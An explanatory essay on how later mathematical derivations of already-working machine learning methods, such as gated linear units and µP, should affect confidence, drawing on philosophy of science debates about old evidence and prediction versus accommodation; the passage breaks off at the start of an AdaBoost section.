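# Deriving machine learning methods after the fact: what a later theory shows about when a method works

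## What does it mean to derive a method after it is found to work?

In machine learning, a later derivation is a mathematical argument for a method that practitioners already knew to work. Often someone tries a change to a neural network, the results improve, other people copy the change, and months or years later a theorist publishes a proof or calculation that explains the improvement. In textbook engineering, by contrast, a designer works out from theory what a bridge will bear before building it. Because the machine learning method was already working before the argument existed, it is unclear how much the argument should add to anyone's confidence in it.

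### How training works

A neural network is a function containing a large number of adjustable numbers, called its parameters. The function consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers $x$ and computes

$$h = \varphi(Wx + b),$$

where the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ hold parameters and $\varphi$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to every entry. A common choice for $\varphi$ is $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The entries of $h$ are the layer's activations, and they become the input to the next layer. Without $\varphi$ there would be no point in stacking layers, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear, and ten layers could do no more than one.

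Training means adjusting the parameters to fit examples. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs fall from the right answers; for numerical predictions it is often the average squared difference. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. Gradient descent then moves all the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

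$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. If $\eta$ is too small, training is very slow. If it is too large, the steps overshoot and the loss can climb. Computing the gradient over every example at every step would be wasteful, so in practice the program estimates it from a small random sample, the batch. This is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and the number of examples in the batch is the batch size. Settings that people choose themselves, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of layers, are called hyperparameters.

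The goal of training is a network that does well on new examples, but a big enough network can reach a low loss on the training examples by memorising them. Practitioners therefore keep some examples out of training and measure the error on both sets. Training error measures how well the procedure fits the examples it has seen, and test error measures how well the result carries over to new examples of the same kind. A method may lower test error by making the training examples easier to fit or by narrowing the gap between the two errors, and these effects need different explanations.

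### Where methods come from

The gated linear unit (GLU) is a good example of a method that was found to work without an explanation. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, contains, at regular intervals, a pair of ordinary layers called the feed-forward part. A GLU replaces the first of these layers with two parallel computations and multiplies their results entry by entry, so that one acts as a gate on the other: $h = \varphi(Wx) \odot Vx$. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tested this and several variants. With the basic GLU, the average score on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, rose from 72.76 to 73.95, although accuracy rose from 77.88 to 87.50 on one component test and fell from 89.29 to 83.93 on another. Shazeer concluded, "We offer no explanation as to why these architectures seem to work", and credited their success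 to "divine benevolence".

The rest of the field adopted GLU variants without a better explanation of why they work. According to Queiruga, in *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$*, these variants now dominate the leading language models, and their success has remained mostly an empirical discovery. Methods are usually adopted this way, after researchers try them and see a benchmark gain.

### What a later derivation can be

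Derivations come in at least four kinds, which offer quite different things.

A convergence guarantee is a theorem that a training procedure will approach a minimum of the loss if the loss meets certain conditions. Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size separately for each parameter, came with such a theorem for convex (bowl-shaped) losses. Its practical performance never depended on the theorem. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) points out that the theorem did not cover the non-convex problems the Adam paper was about, and that the proof later turned out to be wrong.

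Another kind of derivation is a proof that the method equals something already understood. The oldest example predates computers. Legendre published least squares, the practice of fitting a line by minimising squared errors, in 1805, and Gauss gave it a probabilistic footing in 1809. Suppose each observation $y_i$ equals the prediction $\hat{y}_i$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$. Then the negative logarithm of the probability of the data is

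$$\text{constant} + \frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2,$$

so minimising the squared errors is the same act as choosing the line that makes the data most probable. The proof also exposes a condition. Gaussian noise almost never produces wild errors, so where wild errors are common there is now a reason to distrust least squares.

An account of mechanism gives a cause for a method's success, and the GLU has at least two such accounts. Queiruga starts from the fact that multiplying two linear functions of $x$ yields an $x^2$ term, and uses numerical analysis to argue that in function-reconstruction problems the loss falls as $P^{-3}$ for GLUs and only as $P^{-2}$ for plain layers, where $P$ is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters would then cut the loss eightfold instead of fourfold. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) instead explains the GLU through the dynamics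 of training. A condition number is the ratio between the most and the least that a matrix stretches any direction. When it is large, gradient descent moves slowly in some directions because it has to take short steps to stay stable in others. Both accounts could be true, since Queiruga's concerns how well a network of a given size can match a function and the other concerns how training gets there. But one of them may describe a real effect that contributes almost nothing to the benchmark scores.

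Finally, a derivation can yield a formula for a method's settings. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe µP, a rule for scaling hyperparameters with the width of a network's layers. The rule sets the learning rate to $\eta = \eta_0 \cdot \text{width}^c$, with $c$ chosen so that at infinite width training does not diverge and the network's internal features keep changing. An engineer can then tune $\eta_0$ on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and reuse it on a wide one. In experiments with transformers of several widths, the best learning rate shrank as width grew under the usual scaling but stayed nearly constant under µP. Simon and colleagues note that the theory describes a limit far from the widths used in practice, so it does not fully explain its own success.

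All of these differ from what researchers usually call "post-hoc explanation", which is the explanation of individual trained models. For example, when a bank's model turns down a loan application, a software tool might report that income weighed most heavily. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes such an explanation as a second, simpler function built to approximate the model. Critics object that an approximation gives no direct access to what the model computes. Oh replies that science relies on approximations, and that they are useful because they produce hypotheses that experiments can check. Post-hoc explanation concerns one model, and often one output, whereas a later derivation concerns a method and therefore every model trained with it. The two subjects overlap because the tool that produces the explanation is itself a method, and someone may have derived it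 after the fact.

### Working, working for a reason, and working elsewhere

Someone who says "this method works because of R" is usually claiming that the method worked where people tried it and that R is the cause, which is a mechanism claim. Readers tend to infer a transfer claim as well, that the method will work in settings where nobody has tried it.

A hypothetical example shows how different these can be. A team trains a network to forecast a town's electricity demand, and one engineer adds a line of code that halves the network's final output. The team trains the network twenty times with the line and twenty times without it, using the same random starting points for both sets. Test error is lower with the line every time, so it clearly works there.

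The team explains that halving the outputs keeps the forecasts near the average, so that freak days in the data do less damage. They could also prove that halving the outputs cuts their variance to a quarter at the start of training. But it also halves the gradient for every parameter and halves the effect of any parameter change on the forecast, so each training step moves the forecast about a quarter as far. For a single-layer network $f = \tfrac{1}{2} w \cdot x$, the factor is exactly a quarter. The new line does the same thing as dividing the learning rate by four and starting from weights half as large. If the team's learning rate was four times too high, the smaller steps alone could have produced all twenty wins.

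The twenty comparisons fit both explanations equally well, and the theorem doesn't help us choose between them. A test in a second town could, if its engineers have already tuned their learning rate carefully. If the freak-days explanation is right, the extra line should help them too; if the learning-rate explanation is right, it will only slow their training down. A method can also work in new places when the explanation for it is false. If most teams set their learning rates too high, the line would help nearly everywhere, and people would wrongly count each success as evidence for the freak-days explanation.

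Lipton and Steinhardt cite a similar case, in which Melis and colleagues found that a series of published gains came from better-tuned hyperparameters, not from the new network architectures their inventors had credited. When the models were tuned equally, the LSTM, a design hardly modified since 1997, performed best.

The GLU's history shows that evidence of a method's transfer can build up without an explanation of why it works. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) ran the same tests on an unmodified transformer and many proposed modifications. The plain model finished pre-training with a loss of 1.865, the GLU with 1.834 and a variant called GeGLU with 1.807. Two alternative choices of $\varphi$, ELU and SeLU, raised the loss to 1.942 and 1.967. GLUs did not improve every result. The ReGLU variant lowered the loss but scored 21.96 on a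 question-answering test, below the plain transformer's 24.60. Without a trusted account of why GLUs help, there was no principled way to predict that lower score.

### The alchemy dispute

Researchers have disagreed publicly about whether any of this is a problem. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won the test-of-time award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper on random features. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become "alchemy". Alchemists made many useful discoveries, and *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) describes the charge as one of accumulating tricks that work well in practice but that hardly anyone understands.

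In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called Rahimi's word "alchemy" insulting and, worse, wrong. He argued from history that theory often follows invention, as optics followed the telescope, thermodynamics the steam engine, and aerodynamics the airplane. He also said that insisting on theory first had done real damage. By his account, the machine learning community dropped neural networks for over ten years because they lacked convergence guarantees, and turned to methods it could prove things about.

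The history is a good argument against discarding a method just because nobody has derived it, but it gives no reason to believe a derivation that appears later. Steam engines worked even though Carnot's analysis of them rested on a theory of heat as an indestructible fluid, which physicists later abandoned.

In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), posted days after the talk, Rahimi and Recht explained that by rigour they meant above all better experiments, of the controlled kind that physicists run, rather than theorems. They described "because it worked" as a justification of last resort. They also corrected one of their own examples. The talk had presented a training failure as a sign of how fragile gradient descent is, but a colleague traced it to an ordinary software bug, in which a change in rounding turned one of Adam's settings from 0.999 into 1 and caused divisions by zero.

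The addendum also notes that practitioners adjust their networks until the available optimizers can train them. A new optimizer that lowers training error faster can give worse test error, because people selected the network to suit the old one. An experiment therefore tests the optimizer and network together, not the optimizer alone. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* reports that in 2018 Rahimi and several colleagues proposed deleting an algorithm's components one at a time to check whether it still works, and running basic sanity tests on its output.

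Lipton and Steinhardt argue that researchers often present speculation as explanation, and that later authors repeat it as established fact. Their leading example is "internal covariate shift", the original rationale for a method called batch normalization. They contrast this with the paper that introduced dropout, which includes a long speculation about a parallel with sexual reproduction but keeps it in a section labelled as motivation. They also criticize "mathiness", mathematics that impresses more than it clarifies, and admit to it themselves. Steinhardt had once put a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" into a paper whose algorithm had little to do with them. Lipton was told early in graduate school that a paper needed more equations, because equations persuade reviewers. That advice suggests that some derivations get written whether or not they explain anything, so the existence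 of a derivation is not reassuring by itself.

Nine years after the speech, the complaint still has force, and theorists are now making it. Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, so they had no motive to play down what theory has achieved. But they concede that researchers found today's training methods largely by trial and error, that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice" of the field, and that work on large models "remains more alchemy than science". The exceptions they list are narrow: scaling laws that guide how to spend computing power, rules such as µP for carrying hyperparameters from small models to large ones, some methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, and a few optimizers motivated by theory.

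## Why would a later derivation be evidence?

People grow more confident in an explanation when somebody derives a known result from it, and in some famous cases they were surely right to. The reason isn't obvious, because a later derivation adds no new data. The benchmark scores it explains were already published, and anyone can check the algebra without training a network. If evidence means new facts about the world, a derivation doesn't seem to be evidence. Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about why a derivation should raise confidence, mostly using examples from physics and chemistry.

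### The problem of old evidence

The puzzle is easiest to see in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian represents confidence in a hypothesis $H$ as a probability $P(H)$ and, on learning evidence $E$, replaces it with the conditional probability

$$P(H \mid E) = P(H)\,\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}.$$

$E$ supports $H$ if $P(H \mid E)$ is larger than $P(H)$. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that if everyone already knows $E$, then $P(E)$ and $P(E \mid H)$ both equal 1, so the fraction equals 1 and the probability of $H$ doesn't change. On this account a known fact could never support a new theory. But in 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity from a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had established more than half a century earlier, and physicists still count it among the theory's best evidence. The timing, at least, is the same when a theorist derives the known success of a training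 method.

Garber replied in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) that Einstein did learn something new in 1915, namely that his theory entailed the drift. Standard Bayesianism can't represent such a discovery, because it gives every logical truth probability 1 from the start, as if the reasoner saw all the consequences of a hypothesis as soon as it was stated. Garber instead treated "$H$ entails $E$" as an ordinary proposition that a person can be unsure about, and required only that anyone who accepts both $H$ and the entailment also accepts $E$. In his worked case, the reasoner is certain of $E$ and assigns a probability of 0.4 to $H$, 0.4 to the entailment, and 0.3 to both being true. Learning that the entailment holds raises the reasoner's confidence in $H$ from 0.4 to $0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75$.

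That describes the reader of a later derivation well, who knew the method worked but didn't know that a particular mechanism implied it. But confidence rises to 0.75 only because Garber chose 0.3. Had he chosen 0.1, the same discovery would have cut confidence in $H$ to 0.25. So Garber showed that a derivation can raise confidence without any inconsistency, but didn't show when it should. *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (Sprenger, 2015) makes this criticism and also criticizes the condition that Richard Jeffrey supplied to fill the gap. Jeffrey assumed that learning that $H$ either entails or contradicts $E$, without learning which, never makes $H$ less probable. Sprenger objects that having definite consequences makes a theory more worth investigating, but not more likely to be true.

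Garber also made an exception that is important for machine learning. If a theorist built $H$ specifically to account for $E$, and knew from the start that it would, then the fact that it does should add no support for $H$.

In the 1980s, Colin Howson proposed changing the probability function instead of the logic. On his account, how far $E$ supports $H$ depends on how much learning $E$ would raise the probability of $H$ for a person who knew everything they know now except $E$. This is easy to imagine for a series of coin tosses but hard for most scientific facts. Sprenger lists three reasons: $E$ is closely connected to other beliefs, confidence in it may have grown so gradually that there was no moment just before it was known, and without $E$ nobody might have thought of $H$ at all. The problem is especially bad in deep learning. Much of what researchers know about training deep networks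 comes from networks that contain normalization layers, so it is hard to say what they would believe if they didn't know that normalization helps.

Howson defended the proposal in *The 'old evidence' problem* (1991), but later gave it up. In *Putting on the Garber Style?* (Howson, 2017) he concedes that it is incoherent for anyone who takes probabilities to be a person's actual beliefs, since a person who knows $E$ does in fact believe it. He now reads $P(E \mid H)$ as a relation between statements: how probable $H$ and the background theory make $E$, whoever happens to know what. It is convenient here to write Bayes' theorem in terms of odds, where the odds on $H$ are $P(H)$ divided by $P(\text{not } H)$:

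$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Astronomers had measured Mercury's unexplained drift at 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5, and general relativity gave 43. The older theory made such a drift extremely improbable, so the ratio is huge, and general relativity ends up well supported unless its starting odds were tiny.

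The starting odds still matter, as Howson shows with an example in which someone tosses a coin 100 times and records the number of heads. The hypothesis "that was the number of heads, and most of the moon is made of green cheese" gives the record a probability of 1, much higher than the hypothesis that the coin is fair does. The likelihood ratio therefore favours the cheese hypothesis, and we reject it only because its prior probability is so low.

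Howson thinks Garber's answer is wrong. Physicists took Mercury's orbit itself to support relativity, and Howson finds it bizarre to suppose that a piece of mathematics confirmed the theory instead. His objection seems to confuse two questions. A likelihood ratio measures how well a result supports a hypothesis once all the logic is done. It doesn't explain why someone who already knew the result should change their mind when somebody finishes the proof. Sprenger's own solution combines Garber's idea with Howson's deletion of $E$, and Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, objects to it because the scientist whose confidence rose did know $E$. Readers of a later derivation also know the result already, so Garber's question is the relevant one for them. Computer scientists have worked on that question formally too. *A Formal Approach to the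 Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical facts, although it calls the way the algorithm revises them "not very transparent".

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have long debated Garber's exception, the hypothesis built to fit. A theory accommodates a result if someone constructed it to yield that result, and predicts the result otherwise. William Whewell held in the 1840s that a theory which correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts their debate and quotes John Maynard Keynes, who in 1921 called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He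 argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason, added to the data, makes their hypothesis stronger than one made up to match the data, rather than the timing.

Howson used an urn example to refute the opposite extreme, held by some philosophers, that a theory gets no support at all from facts it was built to fit. In the example, you draw many tickets from an urn of black and white ones, returning each after the draw, and then hypothesise that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share you drew. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though you built it from them.

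Timing also can't be what decides whether a fact is evidence for a theory. Einstein knew about Mercury's anomalous orbit in 1915, but he didn't use it to construct his theory. Elie Zahar therefore proposed in 1973 that what matters is whether the theorist used the fact to construct the theory, and most later writers have followed him. By this standard, a derivation published three years after a method could still count as predicting the method's success. This is hard to check, because a theorist who knows what the answer should be can try one set of assumptions after another until the answer comes out, and the published paper will contain only the last set.

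Patrick Maher gave the best-known argument that prediction does count for more. In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) he imagines a coin that someone tosses 99 times, with results that look random. One person watches, reads the 99 results back, and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out exactly right. Both have asserted the same thing, call it $H$, and the same evidence $E$ supports it. But most people would give the first forecast of heads a probability of about a half, and the second a probability close to 1. Writing $O$ for the fact that the forecaster had $E$ when proposing $H$, Maher's claim is

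$$P(H \mid E, \text{not } O) > P(H \mid E, O).$$

Maher's explanation is that the correct forecasts are evidence about the forecaster's method. Suppose the chance that a stranger can foresee coin tosses is one in a billion. A guesser gets 99 right with probability $(1/2)^{99}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{-30}$, so after 99 successes the odds favour a real ability by about $6 \times 10^{20}$ to one. Reciting results that are already known provides no such evidence. Maher proves the inequality from a list of assumptions and says that it fails without them. One is that we are unsure whether the method is reliable. If we already know that it is perfect, or that it is guesswork, prediction normally adds nothing.

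Maher's real example is Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table of 1871, which had 62 elements and gaps for others. Mendeleev described three of the missing elements in detail. When chemists found one of them, confidence in the other two rose sharply. The evidence had grown only from 62 elements to 63, so Maher concludes that chemists were responding to the success of a prediction. Historians have argued at length about this example. Douglas and Magnus judge in *State of the field* (2013) that it is still unclear whether the new elements or the table's neat organisation of the old ones persuaded chemists.

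They also report a qualification from Eric Barnes that applies to machine learning. If enough people forecast a series of coin tosses, someone who gets them all right may just have been lucky. No one could gather enough people to make a lucky perfect score likely for 99 tosses, but explanations of training methods are seldom tested that many times. If 32 theorists each guess at five yes-or-no results, we should expect about one of them to get all five right by luck, and people will remember that theorist's paper rather than the others.

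Marc Lange changed one detail of Maher's story by making the 99 tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails. It then makes little difference whether the forecaster saw the tosses first, because anyone can see how the pattern should continue. Lange concludes that what matters is whether the hypothesis is an arbitrary conjunction, which is philosophers' term for a set of claims where confirming one does nothing to support the others. "The sun contains helium and 17 is a prime number" is one example, and a sequence of random-looking tosses read back from a list is another. People who build theories around known data tend to produce such conjunctions, while people who predict successfully tend not to. A theory that explained a method's success in image networks by one assumption and its success in language models by an unrelated one would fit all the known results, but each result would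 support only half of the theory.

John Worrall thinks the question is about free parameters, and that both of them have missed this. A theory usually has a core and some numbers that the core leaves open. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't fix the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can shine that light through two slits, measure the bright and dark bands, and calculate the wavelength from them. The completed theory is then bound to fit the bands, so they support it only if there is already some other reason to believe that light is a wave. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern for a single slit, that result supports the core. Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013) that the order of events never matters in itself, and that Maher's account is a less well-formulated version of his own.

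Worrall's criterion is practical because a reader can often apply it without knowing what the theorist was thinking, by checking whether any part of the derivation had to be set using the known result. The µP scaling rule does well by this criterion, because its exponent comes from a condition on infinitely wide networks and not from a fit to measured learning rates. But many of the open choices in machine learning theory are assumptions rather than numbers, and they act as free parameters that nobody lists. A theorist can assume that the network is linear or infinitely wide, or that its inputs are Gaussian, and can drop whichever assumption gives the wrong answer.

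Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober offer a way of counting when there are numbers to count. Data contain noise, so a curve with enough adjustable parameters will fit the noise as well as the pattern, and will then do badly on new data. This is the overfitting that machine learning practitioners guard against with a test set. The Akaike Information Criterion scores a model by

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version of the model}) - k,$$

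where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. A model with a log-probability of $-48$ and nine parameters scores $-57$, and loses to one with a poorer fit of $-50$ and three parameters, which scores $-53$. Hitchcock and Sober argue that if we can compute these scores, it makes no further difference who predicted what. If we can't see how a theorist arrived at a theory, a successful prediction is a sign that it isn't overfitted.

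We usually can't compute these for explanations of training methods. Douglas and Magnus point out that the criterion applies to fitting models to data and has no equivalent for higher-level explanatory theories. So prediction keeps its value in this field for lack of an alternative. Peter Lipton's worry about "fudging" also applies. Theorists who stretch a theory to cover an awkward fact are poor judges of how far they have stretched it, and a successful prediction reassures everyone else.

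Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably have failed it. Some philosophers had argued that a hypothesis built to fit the data was sure to fit "no matter what", and so was never at risk. Mayo replies that this phrase is ambiguous. If you compute the average of a class's exam scores and hypothesise that the average is that number, your hypothesis would have fit whatever the scores had been, but it would also have been true. It has passed a very severe test even though it was built from the data. By contrast, she discusses a survey that compared a long list of infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later personality traits. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations would turn up by chance, so a hypothesis picked out afterwards has passed no severe test.

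Mayo's question is useful for judging derivations. The variance theorem in the earlier electricity example would hold even if lower variance had not caused the improvement, so proving it should not change our confidence in that explanation.

*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (Mortera and Thompson, 2025) shows the same thing with numbers in a murder case. The defendant says that he only witnessed the killing and that the killer was Samoan. About one percent of the city's people are Pacific Islanders. DNA from the scene has a profile that is rare in most populations and much more common among Samoans. In the paper's model, a guilty man who already knew this would certainly tell the same story, so the story is worthless as evidence. A guilty man who didn't know would have only a 0.05 chance of happening to tell it, so the story is twenty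 times as probable if a Samoan did it as if the defendant did. The two versions differ only in how easily someone with a false account could have produced the match.

Much of this dispute depends on that quantity. Almost everyone now accepts that prediction can be a useful sign of something else, such as a reliable method or a theory with few adjustable parts. Roger White calls that view uncontroversial and defends a stronger one. He compares theorists to archers and argues that a hit is evidence of good aim, even for observers who have all the available information, because nobody knows exactly how reliable scientific reasoning is.

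Accommodation may even have an advantage over prediction. Finn Dellsén argues that data collected before a theory was proposed are less likely to have been fabricated or massaged to suit it. Later derivations do have this advantage. Shazeer, for example, had no explanation to protect when he published the scores for gated linear units, unlike a theorist who runs the tests of their own theory.

The line between prediction and accommodation isn't always sharp. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) trained a network to spot breast cancer metastases in tissue slides from one Dutch hospital. It ranked a cancerous patch above a healthy one 98% of the time on unseen slides from the same hospital, and 94% of the time on slides from another hospital that prepared its tissue differently. They argue that correct answers on unseen inputs are partly accommodation, to the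 degree that those inputs share patterns with the training data. Their argument is about the outputs of trained models, but it also applies to theories about methods. An explanation fitted to results on one image benchmark hasn't been tested much if its only new success is on a similar benchmark.

### When it is better to look first

Even so, the economist Andrew Chen argues that researchers often shouldn't theorise before they look at the results. In the model of *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (Chen, 2025), each of many ideas has a true quality $\mu$, but researchers see only a measurement $\hat\mu = \mu + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise. Theory rules out some of the ideas. A researcher who theorises first picks at random from those left. A researcher who looks first picks the one with the best measurement and then writes a theory that supports it. That measurement probably overstates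 the idea's quality, because noise probably helped to make it the highest. But looking first also picks better ideas on average, because ideas with higher true quality tend to have higher measurements. Chen gives the example of tuning language models to do well on popular benchmarks, which inflates their scores on those benchmarks but also improves the models.

The argument gets harder when theorists differ. Chen supposes that some work with a good type of theory, which can tell good ideas from bad without data, and others with a bad type, which can't. Only ideas with impressive measurements get published. If everyone has to theorise first, the bad type seldom produces anything impressive, and prediction weeds it out. If everyone may look first, the bad type does very well, because it can fit itself to whatever came out on top. Chen calls the benefit of the weeding Darwinian learning, and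 the benefit of seeing the data statistical learning. Among published ideas,

$$\text{Darwinian} = (g_{\text{first}} - g_{\text{after}}) \times (\text{quality gap between good and bad types}),$$

where $g_{\text{first}}$ and $g_{\text{after}}$ are the shares of good theories when people theorise before and after looking, and the quality gap is the one that exists when they theorise first. Statistical learning is the average improvement in $\mu$ that each type gains from seeing the data, weighted by how common the types are when people look first. Chen proves that looking first yields better ideas exactly when statistical learning exceeds Darwinian learning.

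Chen simulated a case with 100 ideas, very noisy data, and good theories that could eliminate the worst 98 percent of ideas. Looking at the data first made published ideas 30 percent worse than theorising first. The two policies did equally well when good theories could eliminate only 75 percent. Larger samples also favoured looking first, which became the better policy once the spread across ideas was about 1.75 times the noise. Chen concludes that economics should mostly theorise afterwards, because it has large datasets and fairly uniform theories. Machine learning also has large datasets, but its theories range from exact equivalences to loose analogies, which makes weeding out the weak ones more valuable.

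The policy that produces the best ideas may not produce the most trustworthy theories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of published theories are good when people theorise first and 40 percent are good when they look at the data first. Without data, good theories lead to ideas worth 2 and bad ones to ideas worth 1. Darwinian learning, the gain from having more good theories, is then $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$. If seeing the data adds 0.5 to the value of every idea, ideas are worth 1.9 on average when people look first and 1.8 when they theorise first. But looking first also makes 60 percent of the published theories bad. Machine learning could similarly get better methods but worse explanations of why they work if researchers looked at the data first. Chen's result also depends on somebody eventually checking the ideas against new data.

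### A worked example

The size of the boost from a later derivation depends on a few probabilities that people rarely state. All the numbers below are illustrative.

A method works on its original benchmark, and someone proposes that it works because of mechanism $R$. A reader who knows about the benchmark result gives $R$ a probability of 0.30. That figure already takes the result into account, so the result can't count again. The reader then learns, as in Garber's account, that a theorist has derived the result from $R$. If $R$ is the real mechanism, the probability that someone would find such a derivation is 0.9. If it isn't, the probability is still 0.6, because able people who know the answer and can choose their assumptions will often get there anyway. So

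$$P(R \mid \text{derivation}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.9}{0.30 \times 0.9 + 0.70 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.27}{0.69} \approx 0.39.$$

Next comes a risky test, on a consequence of $R$ that nobody had checked. The method passes, which had a probability of 0.8 if $R$ is true and 0.2 if it isn't:

$$P(R \mid \text{derivation and test}) = \frac{0.39 \times 0.8}{0.39 \times 0.8 + 0.61 \times 0.2} \approx 0.72.$$

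The derivation has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and the test has one of 4. The test alone would have raised the reader's probability from 0.30 to 0.63. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the derivation and the test are separate pieces of evidence. If the theorist had already seen the test result and adjusted the derivation to match, the second step would add much less evidence.

The 0.6, the probability that theorists would find a derivation even if $R$ were false, matters more than any other number here. If it were 0.9, the same as when $R$ is true, the reader should stay at 0.30. If it were only 0.1, the derivation alone would raise the probability of $R$ to 0.79, a larger effect than that of the risky test. A figure near 0.1 might be right for a derivation that has no adjustable assumptions and gives an exact number that rival mechanisms get wrong. If a derivation shows only that the method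 "reduces variance" or "smooths the loss", the figure should probably be above 0.6.

Now suppose the reader wants to use the method in a new setting. If $R$ is the mechanism and the setting meets $R$'s conditions, the method will work there with probability, say, 0.9. If $R$ is not the mechanism, the method works for some unknown reason that may or may not apply in the new setting, so let the probability be 0.5. If the reader's confidence in $R$ is $p$, the probability of success is $0.9p + 0.5(1 - p)$. If the new setting violates $R$'s conditions, the 0.9 drops to 0.2 and the 0.5 does not change.

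| What the reader knows | Confidence in $R$ | Success if the setting meets $R$'s conditions | Success if the setting breaks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original result only | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Derivation as well | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Derivation and passed test | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

The last column goes down. In the electricity example, the engineers believed that halving the forecasts helped by limiting the damage from freak days. A stronger case for that belief gives them less reason to expect any benefit in a town with steady demand and no freak days. A good derivation can therefore lower confidence that a method will transfer, even though the method has worked everywhere anyone has tried it.

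## How can an explanation be tested when the result is already known?

A theorist can't predict a result that is already known, but most explanations have other consequences that nobody has checked. An explanation of a training method usually involves a mediator, a measurable quantity through which the method is supposed to work. To test the explanation, experimenters can measure the mediator, change it on its own, or hold it steady while they change the method.

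### Six test designs

The engineers in the earlier example halved their network's forecasts of electricity demand and thought this worked because freak days then did less damage. To test this idea, they first have to measure the damage. They could delete the freak days, retrain the network, and record how far its forecasts for ordinary days move. That distance, the freak-day effect, is the mediator.

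The simplest test is to measure whether the method changes the mediator. If the freak-day effect is as large with the extra line of code as without it, the explanation is wrong, or the engineers have measured the wrong thing. If the effect shrinks, the result is less conclusive, because a method changes many quantities at once. Smaller training steps, for example, might shrink the freak-day effect and also lower test error for an unrelated reason.

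A more demanding test keeps the method but disturbs the effect that is supposed to explain the gain. The engineers could leave the line in and add copies of the freak days to the training data until the freak-day effect is back to its old size. If the network still beats the original one by the same amount, a smaller freak-day effect can't be the reason. If the gain disappears, the explanation is supported, although the extra copies might have cancelled the gain by doing some other harm. Researchers have tested an explanation of batch normalization in this way, by injecting noise after the normalization layers.

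The engineers could also produce the mediator without the method, by taking the line out and shrinking the freak-day effect in some other way, such as capping how much any single day can add to the loss. If test error falls as far as it did with the line, a smaller freak-day effect is enough to produce the gain. A failure is harder to interpret. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, give two reasons why pushing a quantity down directly may not help even if the quantity matters. The added pressure can make the loss harder to minimise, and ordinary training may already be pushing the quantity down, which leaves little to gain.

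If a smaller freak-day effect is what helps, then a method designed to make it as small as possible should beat the halving line. Building and trying that method is a risky test of the explanation, and success would be strong evidence for it. If the method fails, either shrinking the effect further doesn't help or the new method made something else worse, and it can take years to find out which.

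Another option is a random control, which replaces the supposedly active part of a method with noise. Suppose the engineers write a program that finds the freak days and gives them less weight in training. The control gives less weight to the same number of days, chosen at random. If the control works equally well, finding the freak days contributes nothing, however good the theory behind it. If the control does worse, the choice of days matters, though perhaps not for the engineers' reason. Kaon is a random control of this kind for Muon, a recent optimizer.

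Finally, the engineers can predict where the method should stop working, such as in the town with steady demand and no freak days. If the method helps there anyway, something other than the proposed explanation must be producing at least that gain. If it doesn't help, the explanation has passed a test, but a weak one if rival explanations also predict no benefit there. The test is most useful where the explanations predict different results, as in the town whose engineers had already tuned their learning rate.

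### AdaBoost and its margins

Researchers have applied several of these designs to AdaBoost, a method that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in the 1990s. AdaBoost builds one accurate classifier by taking a vote among many crude ones. These crude classifiers, called base classifiers, are often small decision trees, which sort examples through a series of simple tests.

In the two-class version, each training example $x_i$ has a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and a weight $D_t(i)$, and the weights start equal and always sum to one. In round $t$ the program trains a base classifier $h_t$ on the weighted examples and computes its edge,

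$$\gamma_t = \sum_i D_t(i)\, y_i h_t(x_i),$$

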